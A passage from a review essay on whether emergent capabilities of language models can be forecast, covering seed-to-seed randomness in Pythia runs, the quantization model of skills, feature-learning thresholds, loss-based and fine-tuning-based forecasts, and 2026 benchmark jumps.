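Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in pretraining. They used ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned a simple repetition task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied from seed to seed. The probability of the correct token usually rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise between them could have taken up to about 2 billion tokens.

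They then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, leaving the earlier weights unchanged. Copying the patterns of 16 attention heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier model therefore lacked mainly the right attention patterns and could already do most of the rest of the computation.

These results are a problem for any forecast based on Neural LoFi. Dandi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed training set, the features selected by very wide layers no longer depend on the random weights if the relevant eigenvalues are well separated. Runs that differ only in their random weights should then succeed or fail together. The experiments do not refute the theory, because narrower layers could vary more and the theory does not cover attention at all. But a forecast for models of this kind would have to give a probability of success at each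 amount of data rather than a single threshold.

### Many skills and a smooth loss

If individual abilities jump, the smoothness of the overall loss needs an explanation. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, who ran the parity experiments described earlier, starts from three assumptions. A network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful skills first. And the frequency with which the data call for skill k follows a power law:

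pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. A network with the first n skills then has a loss above its floor equal to the combined share of all the others, which is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If instead a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, it requires a training set of τ/pₖ examples for skill k. The loss then falls with the number of examples D as

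loss above the floor ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for model size across six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh, the largest, because it did not fit the trend. If we take this exponent as α, a model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many skills, but its loss above the floor is only 17% lower. The thousandth skill matters for about one token in 22,000, so learning it does not visibly change the average loss. A forecast of the loss can therefore be accurate without showing which skills a model will have.

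The evidence for separate skills is weaker in language models than in the parity task. Michaud and colleagues looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply once, as it would if the prediction depended on one skill, but for most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on many skills. This would also explain why many capabilities have no single threshold, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve.

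The model closely resembles the sequential feature recovery that Wortsman Zurich and colleagues studied.

| | Quantization model | Sequential feature recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns in order | Skills | Hidden features |
| Importance of item i | Its frequency, pᵢ | Its squared strength, λᵢ² |
| Examples needed | τ/pᵢ | d^q/λᵢ², up to a constant |
| How the item appears in the data | At full strength in a few examples | Faintly in every example |
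| Status of the threshold | Assumption | Theorem for a spectral algorithm |
| Prediction for model size | Yes | No |

In both theories, the amount of data needed to learn an item is inversely proportional to its importance, and the remaining error is the total importance of everything not yet learned. If importance falls at the same rate in both, so that α + 1 = 2γ, the loss follows the same power law in the amount of data. We therefore cannot use a smooth loss curve to determine which theory is right, or whether either is.

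Sequential recovery and the quantization model make different predictions when the inputs contain more irrelevant variables. With quadratic features (q = 2), doubling the number of input variables quadruples every threshold in sequential recovery, because four times as many candidate directions produce noise. The quantization model predicts no change unless τ depends on the number of variables.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for the number of parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, so the loss falls faster during training than the model predicts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning to derive a joint formula for model size and data. Repeating a corpus adds no examples of new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when fresh text is scarce. The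 formula forecasts the loss but, like the quantization model, does not identify the skills.

In principle, one could forecast when a model will learn a particular skill by counting how often the training text requires it. One would have to identify those places in the text, estimate τ from skills the model has already learned, and assume that the new skill is no harder than those.

### Why a threshold is not yet a forecast

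Dandi and colleagues call their criterion a "data-driven diagnostic" for the emergence of concepts, because one can estimate the noise floor from the kernel's spectrum. But the criterion also needs the label correlation ρ, and in their test on photographs they took both the noise floor and ρ from the full dataset, which was larger than the sample sizes at which most features appeared.

A small sample is not enough to estimate the threshold, which is n = r²D(r)/ρ², where r is the dominant scale of the noise and D(r) is the residual effective dimension. If r = 1, D(r) = 400 and ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 40,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the noise floor is √(400/1,000) ≈ 0.63, so the largest correlation in the sample is about 0.63 and belongs to a direction that is mostly noise. If we mistake this correlation for ρ, the formula gives a threshold of 400/0.63² ≈ 1,000 examples, which is just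 the sample size.

Below the threshold, the largest sample correlation is roughly the noise floor, r√(D(r)/n), and substituting it for ρ in the formula always gives n. If the true noise is a constant factor below the bound, the formula gives a constant multiple of n instead. The calculation therefore gives no information about a feature that is not yet detectable in the sample.

Forecasting is more promising if someone can name the feature beforehand. The noise floor is high because the algorithm searches over hundreds of directions and picks the largest correlation, but the correlation of one fixed direction has a much smaller sampling error. With labels of ±1 and a Gaussian feature of variance 1, this error is about 0.017 at 10,000 examples. If the formula's unknown constants are close to 1, a quarter of the required data is then enough to measure ρ to within about 17% and predict the threshold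 to within about a third.

Even a feature specified in advance is hard to forecast in a deep layer, because the lower layers learn more features as the training set grows. A forecast would require the representation that those layers will learn from a larger training set, which is not yet available.

We can forecast a feature that nobody can name only by extrapolating a pattern. In the model of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues, the threshold of the i-th feature grows as i^(2γ), so one could estimate γ from the features already found. The hundredth feature needs 6.3 times as much data as the tenth if γ is 0.4, and 10 times as much if γ is 0.5, so small errors in γ become large errors in the forecast. The pattern could also break beyond the range that has been checked. Even an accurate extrapolation would give only the number of features to expect at a given sample size, not what the hundredth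 feature does or which tasks depend on it.

### Forecasts from loss, fine-tuning and precursors

Researchers who want to predict capabilities have mostly worked without a theory of features. The simplest approach uses the pretraining loss, which is fairly predictable. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on. One could therefore forecast a larger model's loss and use a curve fitted to smaller models to estimate its score.

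The curve does not help with a task on which every existing model is still at chance. Du and colleagues found the threshold, a loss of about 2.2, by training models that crossed it, and concluded that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict such abilities. Differences between seeds also limit the method. In the Qwen experiment, the 80 copies had similar training losses that formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU losses fell into separate clusters. Near a threshold, two models with almost the same overall loss can therefore have different capabilities.

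A loss threshold also does not transfer to a different corpus. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) discusses a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows that the choice of text for measuring loss can change how two training corpora compare. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two corpora fell on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on general web text, but one corpus seemed clearly better when they used computer code. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the same change reversed which corpus looked better.

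Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28 (61%), scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or improved suddenly, so only some of these tasks showed capability jumps. The 39% is the share of tasks where a line fit results that were already known. Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so 39% is not a success rate for forecasts.

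Some of the irregularity comes from the details of testing, so a forecast has to specify the test as precisely as the model. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and on three of them the groups found clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores went up and down with scale, while scores improved steadily for the other group, which used a different number of answer options.

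Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, can reveal an ability in models that do not yet show it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. As pretraining loss fell, scores still stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it began at a higher loss still. From this shift they derived a formula that predicts the loss at which scores will begin to rise in models that have not been fine-tuned.

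Neural LoFi would predict a shift of this kind, because the fine-tuning labels depend more strongly on the features the task needs, which lowers those features' thresholds. But most theories of learning would also predict that practice on a task helps. The method also requires training examples, so it only works for capabilities that somebody has already thought of.

Proxy tasks offer an alternative that takes less compute. They are simpler tests on which small models already make progress and whose scores correlate with later success on the harder task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which early scores on such tasks predicted the abilities of larger models. Another approach in the survey uses finer-grained metrics to detect progress that ordinary scores miss, but researchers had tried it only on models of up to 2.4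 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but still partly predictable. Choosing a proxy requires evidence that it correlates with the target ability, which is difficult to obtain before any model has that ability.

The forecasts closest to a theory of features are in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint (Howe, 2026). Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and recorded when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Any forecast based on size, data or settings would give the same time for all 30. Howe instead used the time when each model formed a previous-token head, which induction needs. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training run, and the two times had a rank correlation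 of 0.977.

An ingredient can form for other reasons, though. Howe designed a second artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and blocked induction from developing. The previous-token head still formed, so the forecast was wrong in all ten runs. A stricter signal, which also required the parts of the mechanism to work together, gave no false alarms in either language. But a signal that includes more of the mechanism is closer to the capability itself, so it may give less warning.

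These forecasts concern the order of learning within a training run, while Neural LoFi's thresholds concern the amount of data. The forecasts also depend on knowing the mechanism in advance. Researchers worked out how induction heads function by studying models that already had them, and nobody has an equally complete account of most capabilities of large language models.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

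Recent results from the largest models look like sharp steps beneath a smooth average. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

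This pattern is not evidence for Neural LoFi. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different companies' models, which differ in size, data, architecture and training methods, so the difference between the scores cannot be attributed to growth in a single quantity. Nobody has measured a label correlation or a residual spectrum in either model, or identified a feature that the later one has and the earlier one lacks. An average over many tests would also rise smoothly if individual scores jumped for unrelated reasons, and anyone who looks through enough tests afterwards will find one with a jump.

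The scoring alone could account for a rise of this size. On a hypothetical test with ten independent steps, a model's score would rise from 0.5% to 62.7% if its reliability per step rose from 59% to 95%. The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 62.7% with the harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used context-management features designed by its developer. The scores differ by 37 points, although the model's weights, and so the features it had learned, were the same.
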